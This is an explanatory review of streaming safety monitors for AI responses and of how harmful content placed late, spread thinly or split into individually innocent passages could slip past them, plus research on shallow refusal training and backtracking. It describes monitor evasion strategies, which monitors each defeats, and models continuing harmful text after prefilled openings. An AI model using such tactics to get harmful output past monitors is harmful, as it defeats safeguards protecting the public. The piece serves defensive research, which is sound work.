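# Harmful content placed late or spread thinly in long AI responses, and how to detect it

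## How a response is checked while it is being written

Streaming monitoring checks an AI system's answer for harmful content while the system is still writing it, and cuts the answer off if it finds any. The streaming monitor is a classifier, a program that reads text and outputs a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. AI companies use these monitors as a backup to the model's own training to refuse. Because the monitor has to judge unfinished text, an adversary can try to get harmful material placed near the end of a long and otherwise innocent answer, or scattered through it in small amounts. How well this works depends on what the monitor computes at each step.

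### Writing one token at a time

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses P for the prompt and t₁, t₂, …, tₙ for the tokens of the response. The model generates each token tᵢ from P and all the tokens before it. When it generates token 100, token 900 does not exist yet, so no monitor can read it.

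By default, OpenAI's interface for developers sends nothing until the whole output is ready, according to the company's guide *Streaming responses*. With streaming switched on, an application can display the beginning while the model generates the rest, so people can start reading a long response sooner. In the guide's sample, a one-line joke arrives in twelve pieces, each a single word or punctuation mark. OpenAI warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial text may be harder to evaluate. The moderation scores that developers can request arrive only after the full output.

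A service can check the prompt, the output or both. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs a set of classifiers on both the prompt and the completion, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. A check on the prompt can end an exchange before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the model would have written. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each check in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first public account of the monitors Anthropic built for its Claude models. They replayed a sample of prompts from people they had paid to break the system. With only its own safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of the prompts. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

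Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the separate pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt that led to it. Attackers had been getting the model to write in code words, and such output can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the prompt that set up the code.

### A late verdict or an early one

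The older way to check an output is full detection, in which a classifier judges the response once, after it is complete. The classifier then has the full context. But the service must either hold the text back until the check is done, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately and withdraw it if the classifier flags it, by which time the user may have read it. Exposure means the harmful tokens that a user has already received when the monitor stops the response.

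The same choice arises on a smaller scale for each piece of text that a streaming monitor checks. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells guardrails with two modes, described in its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In synchronous mode, the guardrail holds each chunk until the scan finishes, which adds delay. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk immediately, so the user may see inappropriate content until the scan catches up. The amount of text checked at a time varies widely between systems. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whole sentences, and the monitor in *ADTGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) checks every token before release.

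An early verdict limits exposure, but it rests on a fragment, which can mislead. Li and colleagues give the example of a response that seems responsible at first, calling poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, but then says "However" and gives a step-by-step guide. A harmless passage on a sensitive subject can also look alarming until the next sentence makes its purpose plain. *FreoStream* (2026) says that because streaming monitors lack future tokens, they block sensitive but benign text and get worse at catching jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

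Running a full-detection classifier repeatedly on the growing text might combine the advantages of both approaches, but it takes a lot of compute. If the classifier rereads the whole text after every 32 new tokens, it makes 100 passes over a 3,200-token response and reads 161,600 tokens, about fifty times the length of the response. A monitor that keeps its internal state from one token to the next reads each token only once.

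### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A monitor's score is its estimate of how harmful a text is, usually between 0 and 1. A paragraph on how to descale a kettle might score 0.02 and a recipe for a nerve agent 0.97. The threshold is the score at which the monitor acts, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.8 would end a response that scored 0.81.

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the monitor catches. If it stops 184 out of 200, its recall is 92% and it misses 16. The false positive rate is the share of innocent responses that it stops. If it stops 46 out of 1,000, the rate is 4.6%. Lowering the threshold raises both numbers. Neither is much use alone, since a monitor that stopped every response would have perfect recall.

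The false positive rate also depends heavily on which innocent responses are tested. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 4.6% for one widely used streaming monitor on harmless responses that share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in ordinary traffic to Claude. These figures can't be used to rank the two monitors, because they come from very different text. On a commercial service with ten million innocent responses a day, even a 0.05% rate would cut off 5,000 of them.

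### Two streaming designs

The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues is a language model with an added value head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at each token into a probability. After every token, the classifier estimates how likely it is that the full output, including the part not yet written, will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the service stops the stream.

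What the score means depends on how the classifier was trained. Each training text has a single label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's prediction with that label after every token and added up the errors. (They also trained the classifier to predict the next token, which steadied the training.) A text that turns harmful only in its last tenth is therefore labelled 1 from its first word. Kavumba and colleagues object that such labelling marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin a harmful text. The objection is fair, but harmless texts begin with the same words and lower the prediction. If 30 of every 100 training texts with a given opening are harmful, the prediction with the smallest error after that opening is 0.3, so an early score is limited by how well the early text indicates whether the whole text is harmful.

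Once the service cuts a response off, a lower score at the next token cannot undo the stop. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually, during training, from the score at each token to the highest score so far. If four successive tokens score 0.02, 0.10, 0.65 and 0.20, the highest so far runs 0.02, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65. A single high score on a harmless text is then penalized at every later token, so the classifier learns to raise the score only on good evidence. They made the change gradually because training on the maximum corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

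Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, checks every token of a response as it arrives. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, built it by attaching two classification heads to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model. One head classifies the user's prompt once, at its final token, and the other classifies each token of the response. Each head assigns probabilities to the labels safe, controversial and unsafe, for instance 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a companion output gives the type of harm. An operator can count controversial as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The monitor flags a response only when it labels two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial.

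The monitor reads the whole prompt, then reads the response one token at a time, keeping its state from one token to the next. According to Qwen's model card, this works best with models that split text into tokens the way Qwen3 does. For any other model, the operator must first convert the text into Qwen3's tokens.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's score also means something different from the score in Anthropic's design. Zhao and colleagues labelled tokens as safe until the text itself becomes unsafe, and as unsafe from that point, called the onset. Qwen3Guard-Stream is meant to detect that the onset has passed, whereas Sharma's classifier is meant to predict whether it will ever come. If a response has a long harmless opening, a perfect version of Qwen3Guard-Stream would flag nothing until the onset, while a perfect version of Sharma's classifier would flag the response as soon as the opening contained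 any sign of later harm.

Zhao and colleagues compared the streaming monitor, which works on fragments, with a sibling that reads the complete response. On average, the streaming version scored only about two points lower on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. They also tested its timing against 813 responses in which human annotators had marked the first unsafe sentence, and the monitor's first flag fell inside that sentence in about 86% of cases. However, Kavumba and colleagues found that in 91% of the examples the marked sentence was the first one in the response. The test therefore shows that the monitor reacts quickly to responses that are harmful from the start, but it provides very little evidence about how quickly the monitor reacts to harm that begins two thousand tokens in.

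### Activation probes

Both of these monitors are separate language models that run alongside the one writing the response. An activation probe needs less computation. It is a small classifier that reads the writing model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers that the model computes to produce each token and normally discards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language companion to the 2026 paper, describes the approach as reusing computation that the model has already done, so it adds almost none.

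The simplest version, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues write the score as σ(Wᵀψ + b), where ψ holds the activations, W the weights, b is the constant and σ is the function that converts the sum. For example, a probe on a toy model with three activations might have weights of 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 and a constant of −2.5. If the activations at one token are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.6 − 2.5 = −0.6, and the score is about 0.35. If the activations at the next token are 3.0, −1.0 and 2.0, the sum is 2.0 and the score rises to about 0.88.

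A probe reads the writing model's internal activations, so only someone who runs that model can use one, and a probe built for one model does not work on another. Its scores can also vary sharply from token to token, as the toy example suggests. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw sums over a sliding window of tokens during training, because otherwise a single token with an unusually high activation could cause an entire harmless exchange to be flagged.

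### Why each extra token is another chance of a false alarm

That last problem is general. Suppose a monitor stops the response at the first token whose score passes the threshold, and each token of innocent text has a chance q of passing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the monitor wrongly stops an innocent response of n tokens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in 10,000, that probability is about 1% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 39% for 5,000 tokens.

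Real mistakes are not independent, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context and tend to be misjudged together, so the true growth is slower than this. But the chance of wrongly stopping a response still cannot fall as the text gets longer, because the highest score so far can only rise or stay the same. A response wrongly stopped at token 300 is a false positive even if every later token would have been innocent. The per-response false positive rate, which is the share of innocent responses stopped at any point, is therefore the rate that matters to users. To keep it at 0.05% for responses of 1,000 tokens, under the independence assumption, q would have to be about one in two million. False positives compound in the same way when a monitor checks text in segments.

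Li and colleagues trained a classifier with seven billion parameters on complete responses, then ran it on the growing text after every token. They counted a response as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of tokens, at most ten. Compared with checking only complete responses, this raised recall from 92% to 98%, but it also raised the share of innocent responses wrongly flagged from 6.7% to 36.8%. Li and colleagues blame the mismatch between training on whole texts and judging fragments, and a version they trained on fragments did reduce that share to 2.3%. But one would also expect slightly higher recall and far more false alarms from giving a classifier hundreds of chances to flag a response instead of one.

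Requiring more flagged tokens before stopping a response reduces false alarms but lets more harmful responses through. Li and colleagues trained detectors for streaming, and a rule of stopping at the first flagged token caught about 99% of harmful responses. About 84% of the responses it stopped were harmful. As they raised the required number of flags towards ten, that share rose to about 98%, while the share of harmful responses caught fell to about 91%. The rule with more flags misses harmful responses that set off only a few, which may well include those with very little harmful text.

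### What each side wants

The adversary succeeds by reading enough harmful text to be useful before the monitor stops the response. The defender has to prevent this within limits that Sharma and colleagues set out: the monitor must add little computation or delay, text must keep streaming to the user, and few innocent responses may be stopped. Their first prototype held up well against attackers but refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, too much for commercial use. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, and Anthropic reports that its 2026 system adds roughly 1% to computation. The service must also act quickly when the monitor flags harmful text. During testing of the prototype, one attacker appeared to have beaten the classifier, but Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text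 and a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through.

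## Late, sparse and jointly harmful content

An adversary who can shape a long response can vary where the harmful text begins, how much of it there is, how many pieces it is split into, and whether any piece is harmful by itself. Discussions of long text often conflate these properties, but they need separate definitions because a monitor that handles one may fail on another.

### Four definitions

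The onset, o, is the position at which a response first becomes harmful. To find it, a careful judge reads the prompt and then the response, one passage at a time, until a passage makes the text so far harmful. The onset is the first word of that passage. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) uses nearly the same rule for an open streaming monitor, placing the onset at the first character of the earliest span that makes the response unsafe.

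The harmful share, s, is h/N, where h is the number of words in the harmful passages and N is the number of words in the text being judged.

Let k be the number of harmful passages separated by innocent text. Harm is sparse when k is large and each passage is short, though there is no natural cut-off.

Let j be the smallest number of passages that would be harmful if read together without the rest of the response. Ordinary harm has j = 1, and harm is joint when j is 2 or more. For joint harm, h counts the words of every passage in the combination. The clearest published version of this idea, *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), pairs images with questions that look ordinary alone but become harmful next to the image. A model first checks the question without the image to make sure the wording isn't already harmful, and a later check confirms that the combination is.

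Suppose a model writes a 2,000-word guide to glazing pottery that contains four passages of dangerous instructions, H1 to H4. Each is 15 words long and harmful by itself. They begin at words 801, 1,201, 1,601 and 1,901. Then o = 801, s = 60/2,000 = 3%, k = 4 and j = 1.

The share depends on which text the monitor judges. For a monitor that judges all the text up to the end of H1, at word 815, the share is 15/815, or about 1.8%. For one that judges a 100-word segment starting at H1, it is 15%, about eight times as large.

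### How the four come apart

The table compares this guide with four other responses of the same length.

| Response of 2,000 words | o | s | k | j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four harmful passages of 15 words each | 801 | 3% | 4 | 1 |
| One harmful passage of 60 words | 801 | 3% | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful throughout the last 400 words | 1,601 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| One harmful passage of 20 words, near the start | 21 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
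| Four innocent passages of 15 words each, harmful only together | 1,901 | 3% | 4 | 4 |

Harmful content can come late without being sparse. The response that turns harmful at word 1,601 has twenty times the harmful share of the one that turns harmful at word 21. If a monitor missed only the first response, the cause would be position, and if it missed only the second, dilution. The top two rows differ only in k. The first and last rows have passages of the same length in the same places, but in the last row every sentence is harmless on its own, and the onset comes 1,100 words later, at the passage that completes the set.

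In existing collections of harmful responses, the harm rarely starts late. Lenin and colleagues built a first training set with 144,721 unsafe responses, and only 2.2% of them had any safe text before the harm. The Sing Team at Ant Group (2026), in *SingProbe Technical Report*, also found that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start. *Kelp* (2025), which describes a streaming monitor from Alibaba, seems to contradict both, since only 1.25% of its samples had their first harmful word among the first ten words. Different data may explain some of the gap, and so may the choice to mark harm by span or by word. If a response opens with "Sure, here are the steps", a judge looking for a harmful span may start it at "Sure", while a judge looking for a harmful word will pass over the whole opening. A difference of ten or twenty words matters little for studying harm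 that begins a thousand words in, but it makes statistics about "late" harm hard to compare across datasets.

### Hard cases

All four definitions depend on someone judging a passage harmful, and a mention of something dangerous isn't enough. Under the labelling rules in *SentGuard*, a text is safe if it discusses a dangerous topic without giving actionable help. Lenin and colleagues draw a similar line based on operational detail, actionability and the direction of intent. For example, a history lecture might name the process by which a First World War army made its gas. By either standard, the lecture has no onset and a harmful share of zero, however often it names the process. It would have an onset if the lecturer went on to give quantities and conditions that a reader could follow.

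Where that happens depends on the policy. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their monitor and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to disagreements about policy (some errors had more than one cause). So a fair share of the apparent monitor failures near this boundary reflect uncertainty about h.

An answer that restates a harmful request and then declines is easier to classify. The restatement gives the user nothing new, so the answer has no onset. Such an answer is still hard for a monitor to handle, because a harmful answer can open the same way. Lenin and colleagues place the onset where the instructions start, whether the text before them is a restatement with a caveat or a refusal such as "I can't help with that". The harmless and harmful versions may be identical up to that point, and a monitor that reports whether harm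 has already appeared should not flag either one before then. Monitors often flag them anyway. According to SentGuard's model card, hosted by FriendliAI, the monitor may block answers that describe a harmful topic before declining, even in its more permissive mode.

A safety manual is the hardest of the three to judge. A reader can learn how to make a toxic gas from a warning never to combine two cleaning products. Most policies would rightly allow the warning, since it is common knowledge and prevents accidents. The judge has to weigh how much the warning adds to what a reader could already do, and the wording alone is not enough to decide that. In a long industrial manual, each warning may be standard, but a dozen of them, taken from different chapters and reversed, might come close to a harmful procedure. That would be joint harm with a large j, and the judge would have to decide whether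 the collection gives a malicious reader anything that the separate warnings do not.

### Whether joint harm has an onset

Formally it does, as long as the judge labels growing prefixes (everything up to a given point) instead of isolated sentences. *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces SingStreamBench, a test set built this way. A language model reads the first sentence of a response, then the first two, and so on until it calls the text unsafe. The onset is the start of the last sentence added. For the last row of the table, a perfect judge would place the onset at word 1,901.

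The procedure assumes that a text cannot become harmless again once it has become harmful. *SentGuard* explicitly checks its data for this, allowing no safe prefix after an unsafe one unless the annotators correct the earlier label. The assumption is reasonable for dangerous instructions, because the reader can still use them after reading a disclaimer. It is weaker where later text changes what the earlier text meant, for instance by revealing that a quoted threat came from a play.

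Even so, the onset is less informative to a monitor's designer when harm is joint. The passage at word 1,901 is harmless on its own. If H1 and H4 changed places, the onset would stay at word 1,901 but fall on the passage that had been harmless at word 801, so nothing in a passage's wording marks it as the onset. For this reason, *SingProbe Technical Report* avoids labelling single tokens, noting that harm is often compositional and that an isolated token has no stable label. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about harm that depends on distant context.

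The point where the text becomes harmful is also less certain. A chemist might be able to supply H4 from general knowledge, so for that reader the text would already be harmful at H3, word 1,601. Two careful judges could disagree by 300 words here, but would probably disagree by only a sentence on a single dense passage. An interval from 1,601 to 1,901 therefore describes this case more accurately than one number. *SentGuard* uses the label "uncertain" for prefixes with signs of risk but incomplete evidence, which would suit the text in that interval.

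*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* places the onset of harm at the first token that passes two tests. A high proportion of the continuations sampled from that point must be unsafe, and a language model acting as judge must agree that the text is already unsafe there. When harm depends on several pieces together, the two tests could be met at very different points. If there are four pieces and three have appeared, most continuations might well supply the fourth, while the judge would still see only innocent text. Because a token must pass both tests, the onset would usually fall late.

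Most data on timing leaves out joint harm. Li and colleagues kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was labelled harmful, which excludes purely joint harm. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses, chosen because their unsafe spans were easy to locate. SingStreamBench's labelling method could handle joint harm, but none of its six groups of test cases is designed to include it. Published figures on how quickly monitors react are therefore for j = 1.

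### Four neighbouring problems

A long prompt can bury a harmful request in innocent text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) embedded short harmful samples in up to 32,000 words of Wikipedia text and tested prompts and responses separately. As the harmful share shrank, recall fell about as steeply for responses as for prompts, so the evidence on dilution also applies to output, at least for verdicts on finished text. Because each sample stayed in one piece, the experiment cannot show what happens when harmful content is spread thinly or when passages are harmful only in combination.

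Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) came closer to testing sparse harm in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They mixed hateful, offensive or toxic comments with harmless ones and asked three general-purpose models with seven or eight billion parameters to list the harmful sentences. The models found explicit abuse more reliably than implicit abuse. This difference should hold for output too, because it concerns the wording. The models also did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning, but that result does not carry over to streaming, where a harmful passage is always the newest text when it arrives. The comments were unrelated to one another, so the test contained no argument or procedure that ran from one sentence to the next.

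An attacker can also hide a request by scattering its parts across the prompt. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies prompts that end in a harmless-looking question, where the model must infer the harmful aim from information spread through the context. The input is jointly harmful, but the response counts as a successful attack only if it fulfils the harmful aim, and it may do so in plain words from the first sentence. The study measures whether the model refuses, so it provides little evidence about whether an output monitor could recognise joint harm.

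Lenin and colleagues list slowly escalating conversations among the reasons to check output, because each request can look acceptable in isolation. The harmful reply at the end of such a conversation may still have o = 1 and a share near 100%. Evaluations usually score that reply as a whole. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025), for example, a judge rates only the second reply, from 1 to 5, and uses the first exchange as context. Such scores show that earlier turns can weaken a model's refusals, but not where in a reply the harm occurs. Unlike a single long response, a conversation also gives the service a new prompt to check at every turn and a pause in which to run full detection on the previous reply.

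**Encoded or metaphorical output.** A response in code words can be harmful from beginning to end, and it is hard to detect because its meaning is disguised, not because the harm is late or sparse. Just as an exchange classifier needs the prompt to interpret the code, a monitor needs every piece in its input to recognise joint harm. If the response contains both the key and the coded text, and neither is harmful alone, the case is joint harm with j = 2.

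**Requests split over separate sessions.** Someone could ask for each part of a dangerous procedure in a different conversation, perhaps from different accounts. No single response would then have a harmful onset, so even a perfect monitor of single responses would have nothing to flag. Detection would require linking sessions, which raises identity and privacy questions that don't arise when monitoring a single response as it streams. A monitor's recall on joint harm within one response would therefore be poor evidence of how well split requests can be detected. Still, a detector that couldn't combine four passages in one response would probably also fail to combine them across four conversations.

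### Which monitors each property should trouble

Late onset alone should have little effect on a monitor that scores every token and acts on the highest score. It should cause more problems for monitors that can read only a limited length or weren't trained on late harm. Lenin and colleagues trained their monitor on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and score longer responses in two windows, one at the start and one at the end. If the monitor ran only once, on a finished response of 6,000 tokens, it would miss at least 1,900 tokens in the middle. One could test the effect of onset by moving the same passage later in a response of fixed length, which keeps s constant. Adding harmless text before the passage would change both onset and s.

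A low harmful share should mainly reduce recall for monitors that reach one verdict from the whole text, either by averaging token scores or by compressing it into a final judgement. This includes full detection, even though it has the complete context. A monitor that takes the maximum score should lose much less recall as the harmful share falls. However, long responses give it more chances of a false alarm, so a fair comparison requires both kinds of monitor to have the same per-response false positive rate.

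The prediction for sparse harm depends on how strong each piece is. Splitting a passage gives the monitor more chances to catch it. If the monitor had a 40% chance of catching each of four passages, independently, it would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. Sparse harm should help the adversary only if the pieces become weaker or shorter as their number grows, so that each stays below the threshold or ends before the monitor's rule is satisfied. For example, the multilingual version of the monitor from Lenin and colleagues needs three consecutive tokens with high scores. Rules that add up moderate evidence over the whole response should do better in these cases than rules that look for a single high score.

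Joint harm should defeat any monitor that judges passages separately, whatever threshold it uses, because no single passage is harmful. A monitor that reads continuously should also fail if its memory horizon is shorter than the distance between the pieces, which is 1,100 words from H1 to H4 in the example. Combining the passage scores afterwards may not be enough. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) scores segments of a long text with an existing classifier and combines the scores according to how the segments relate, such as one explaining another. It reports better detection and fewer false positives on long text. But if all four passages score 0.02, there is very little harm in the scores to combine, however the passages relate. Full detection by a capable model should do best on joint harm, since it is the only method certain to have every piece in its input. This prediction would be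 wrong if a monitor that checked isolated sentences matched it at the same false positive rate.

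## Whether the model stops itself late in a response

The first defence is the model itself, which can refuse to write harmful text before a monitor has to catch it. It usually refuses in its opening words, which works when the prompt makes the harm plain. But if the prompt gives little sign that a dangerous passage will follow 1,600 words of ordinary explanation, the model has to stop partway through its answer, and standard safety training does little to prepare it for that.

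### Safety training acts mainly on the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared a model's predictions before safety training (the base model) and after it (the aligned model). They generated a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions and ran the same answers through both models. At every position, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)), where the sum is over every possible next token w, P is the aligned model's probability and Q is the base model's.

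Suppose only two next words are possible. If the base model gives the harmful word a probability of 0.9 and the refusing word 0.1, and the aligned model reverses those probabilities, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. If the two models give the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model's next-word predictions were close to the base model's.

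The opening of a response also strongly affects the rest of it. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look fairly safe even if training has taught it only to begin with a refusal.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found that, across 800 test prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused 478 times within the first five tokens and only twice after that. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused less than 25% of the time when its response already contained 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

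### Why the effect fades

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Qi and colleagues point out that training can bring this product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. Ordinary training does little to correct this. The example responses people write don't start out harmful and then switch to a refusal, and in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever reaches the harmful text that would lower its reward.

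Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training may barely change a model's predictions late in a response. In standard training, the push on the correct next token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, p might be 0.05 and the push 0.95. A few words in, even a base model can often predict how the refusal continues, so p might be 0.98 and the push 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that if p stays above 1 − ε at late positions, the gradients there are at most a constant times √(2ε), and that training leaves late predictions nearly unchanged.

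The measured probabilities rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the theorem's bound is no tighter than the one that holds for any token, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Left-to-right writing may not fully explain the effect either. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several rounds, and found that a refusal phrase still improved safety most in the leading positions. The training data probably matters too, because refusals nearly always come first in it.

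### Training on responses that turn back

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy in which they trained the model on responses that start harmfully and then refuse. They used 256 harmful instructions. Half the time the target was an ordinary refusal, and half the time the refusal followed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in everyday instructions with the model's original answers, to keep those answers from changing. In tests where the response began with 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the share of harmful continuations fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. Ordinary answers got slightly worse, with the model's win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

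The protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a version of Gemma 2 with this kind of training refused only 47–61% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the test set. That is much better than the original model's 0–1.3%, but the decline suggests that the model had partly learned to refuse within a range of positions instead of learning a general rule.

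*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* goes further by training the model to predict "sorry" at every position of a harmful response. Compared with ordinary safety training, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 70.6% to 8.8%, and average helpfulness barely changed (81.9 to 81.4). On Meta's own instruction-tuned version, the average attack success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.2%, but average helpfulness also fell, from 89.3 to 87.0. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found effects beyond the opening. At positions 20 to 100, a measure of how strongly models suppress unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 with its training. The measurements stopped at position 128, which is early in a long response.

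Lyu and colleagues tested whether such training carries over to harm after a safe opening, using partial responses that began as refusals and turned harmful at a random point. With ordinary safety training, Llama 2 continued the harm in 77–86% of cases. Training on harmful openings reduced this to 18–34%, compared with 4–21% when the harm came first. The rate fell to 3–6% when they trained on the positions within a refusal where the model was most likely to continue the harm. Training on harm at many positions helps, but the safe openings in this test were refusals, not the long innocent answers an adversary might request.

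### Deleting what the model has written

A model can also learn to discard an unsafe response and start again. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to emit a reset token when their response became unsafe. The software then discards the response text before the token. The researchers rewarded resets that replaced an unsafe response with a safe one and discouraged resets of safe text. On 1,033 harmful prompts, the share of unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama 3 and from 10.6% to 6.1% for a small Gemma model.

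Llama reset on about half of those prompts. The comparison model wrote unsafe text far less often than that, so many of the resets were false alarms. On the same prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful text, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Resets almost never occurred on ordinary requests. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 6.67 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.05 to 4.96 for Gemma.

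A full reset works poorly for late harm. If 20 harmful words appear near the end of a 2,000-word answer, the reset discards nearly 2,000 harmless words. It also conflicts with streaming, since the user may already have read the deleted text.

Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking for Safety*, therefore trained models to go back only as far as the harmful passage and replace it. Their 128,000 training examples included responses that began acceptably and turned harmful at any point, sometimes more than once. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, simplified the correction to a command that deletes the last X tokens. The service keeps a small buffer of unsent text so that it can delete the passage before the user sees it. If the buffer holds fewer than X tokens, part of the harmful passage reaches the user.

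In the 2026 training, a language model judge assigned the rewards. A safe response earned +1, as did a necessary deletion followed by safe, useful text. The penalties were 1 for leaving harm in place, 0.5 for deleting harmless text, and 0.2 for a failed correction. The judge had to be accurate, but not perfect. Replacing it with one that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98% raised the rate of harmful responses to ordinary harmful requests from 1–2% to 2–4%.

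The choice of training examples mattered more for ordinary answers. A model trained on the 2025 style of data won 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model. When Sel and colleagues then built examples by inserting violations into the model's own good answers, the win rate rose to 49.4%. After the full 2026 training, scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original scores.

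### Asking the model again at intervals

*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes reusing models' existing tendency to refuse at the start of a response. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the response, adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the response. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original continues. The method requires no training, and it works because the model has learned to refuse right after this marker.

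After 500 harmful tokens, Zhang and colleagues got Gemma 2 to refuse 79–94% of the time this way, and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 95%. A variant that reads the model's internal state at the marker, instead of waiting for a written refusal, stayed near 100% up to 2,500 tokens. On seven sets of ordinary questions, the written checks wrongly stopped at most 0.6% of Gemma's answers. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, they stopped 6.2%. These figures count a stop at any check, but answers to such questions are usually short, and a 5,000-token response checked every 100 tokens would have 50 chances of a false alarm. Checking that often also makes the model write up to a fifth more text.

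*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead places the decision before the reply. The model writes an assessment, then commits to answering or refusing. Safety training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and the difference gradually faded afterwards. This makes the decision harder to skip. But when only the reply would reveal the harm, an early assessment has the same limitation as a check on the prompt, because the reply doesn't exist yet.

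### When the opening is innocent

In most of these experiments the response is harmful from its first token (onset 1, harmful share 100%), and "depth" means how much harmful text is already there. Late harm after an innocent opening is a different condition, and it isn't obvious whether the model should do better or worse. It might do better because the tendency to continue as it began, which keeps a harmful answer harmful, should also keep an innocent answer innocent. The model would also have to start the harmful passage itself, a step that tests with harmful openings skip. It might do worse because it is then far from the position where it usually refuses, and repeated checks would have less harmful text to detect, perhaps 60 harmful words among 2,000 instead of 500 harmful tokens in a row.

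Two experiments do test responses that open innocently. In 2025, Sel and colleagues tested 100 responses that began helpfully and then contained the start of a toxic passage. Instruction-tuned models continued the toxicity in 52–69% of cases, and models trained to backtrack, or delete text they had written, did so in 6–9%. In 2026, Sel and colleagues placed harmful passages partway through harmless answers in ten categories, including health, finance and dangerous content. Instruction-tuned models continued the harm in 68–81% of cases, and models trained with rewards for backtracking did so in 3–7%. Reinforcement learning without those rewards left the rate at 61–72%, so the ability to backtrack seems to account for most of the reduction.

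These results are encouraging for cases where harmful content starts late in a response. However, the researchers supplied the start of each harmful passage, so the tests still measure whether a model stops, not whether it would have started. The published tables also combine results from all positions, so they can't show whether recovery is worse at word 2,000 than at word 200. The models had at most nine billion parameters.

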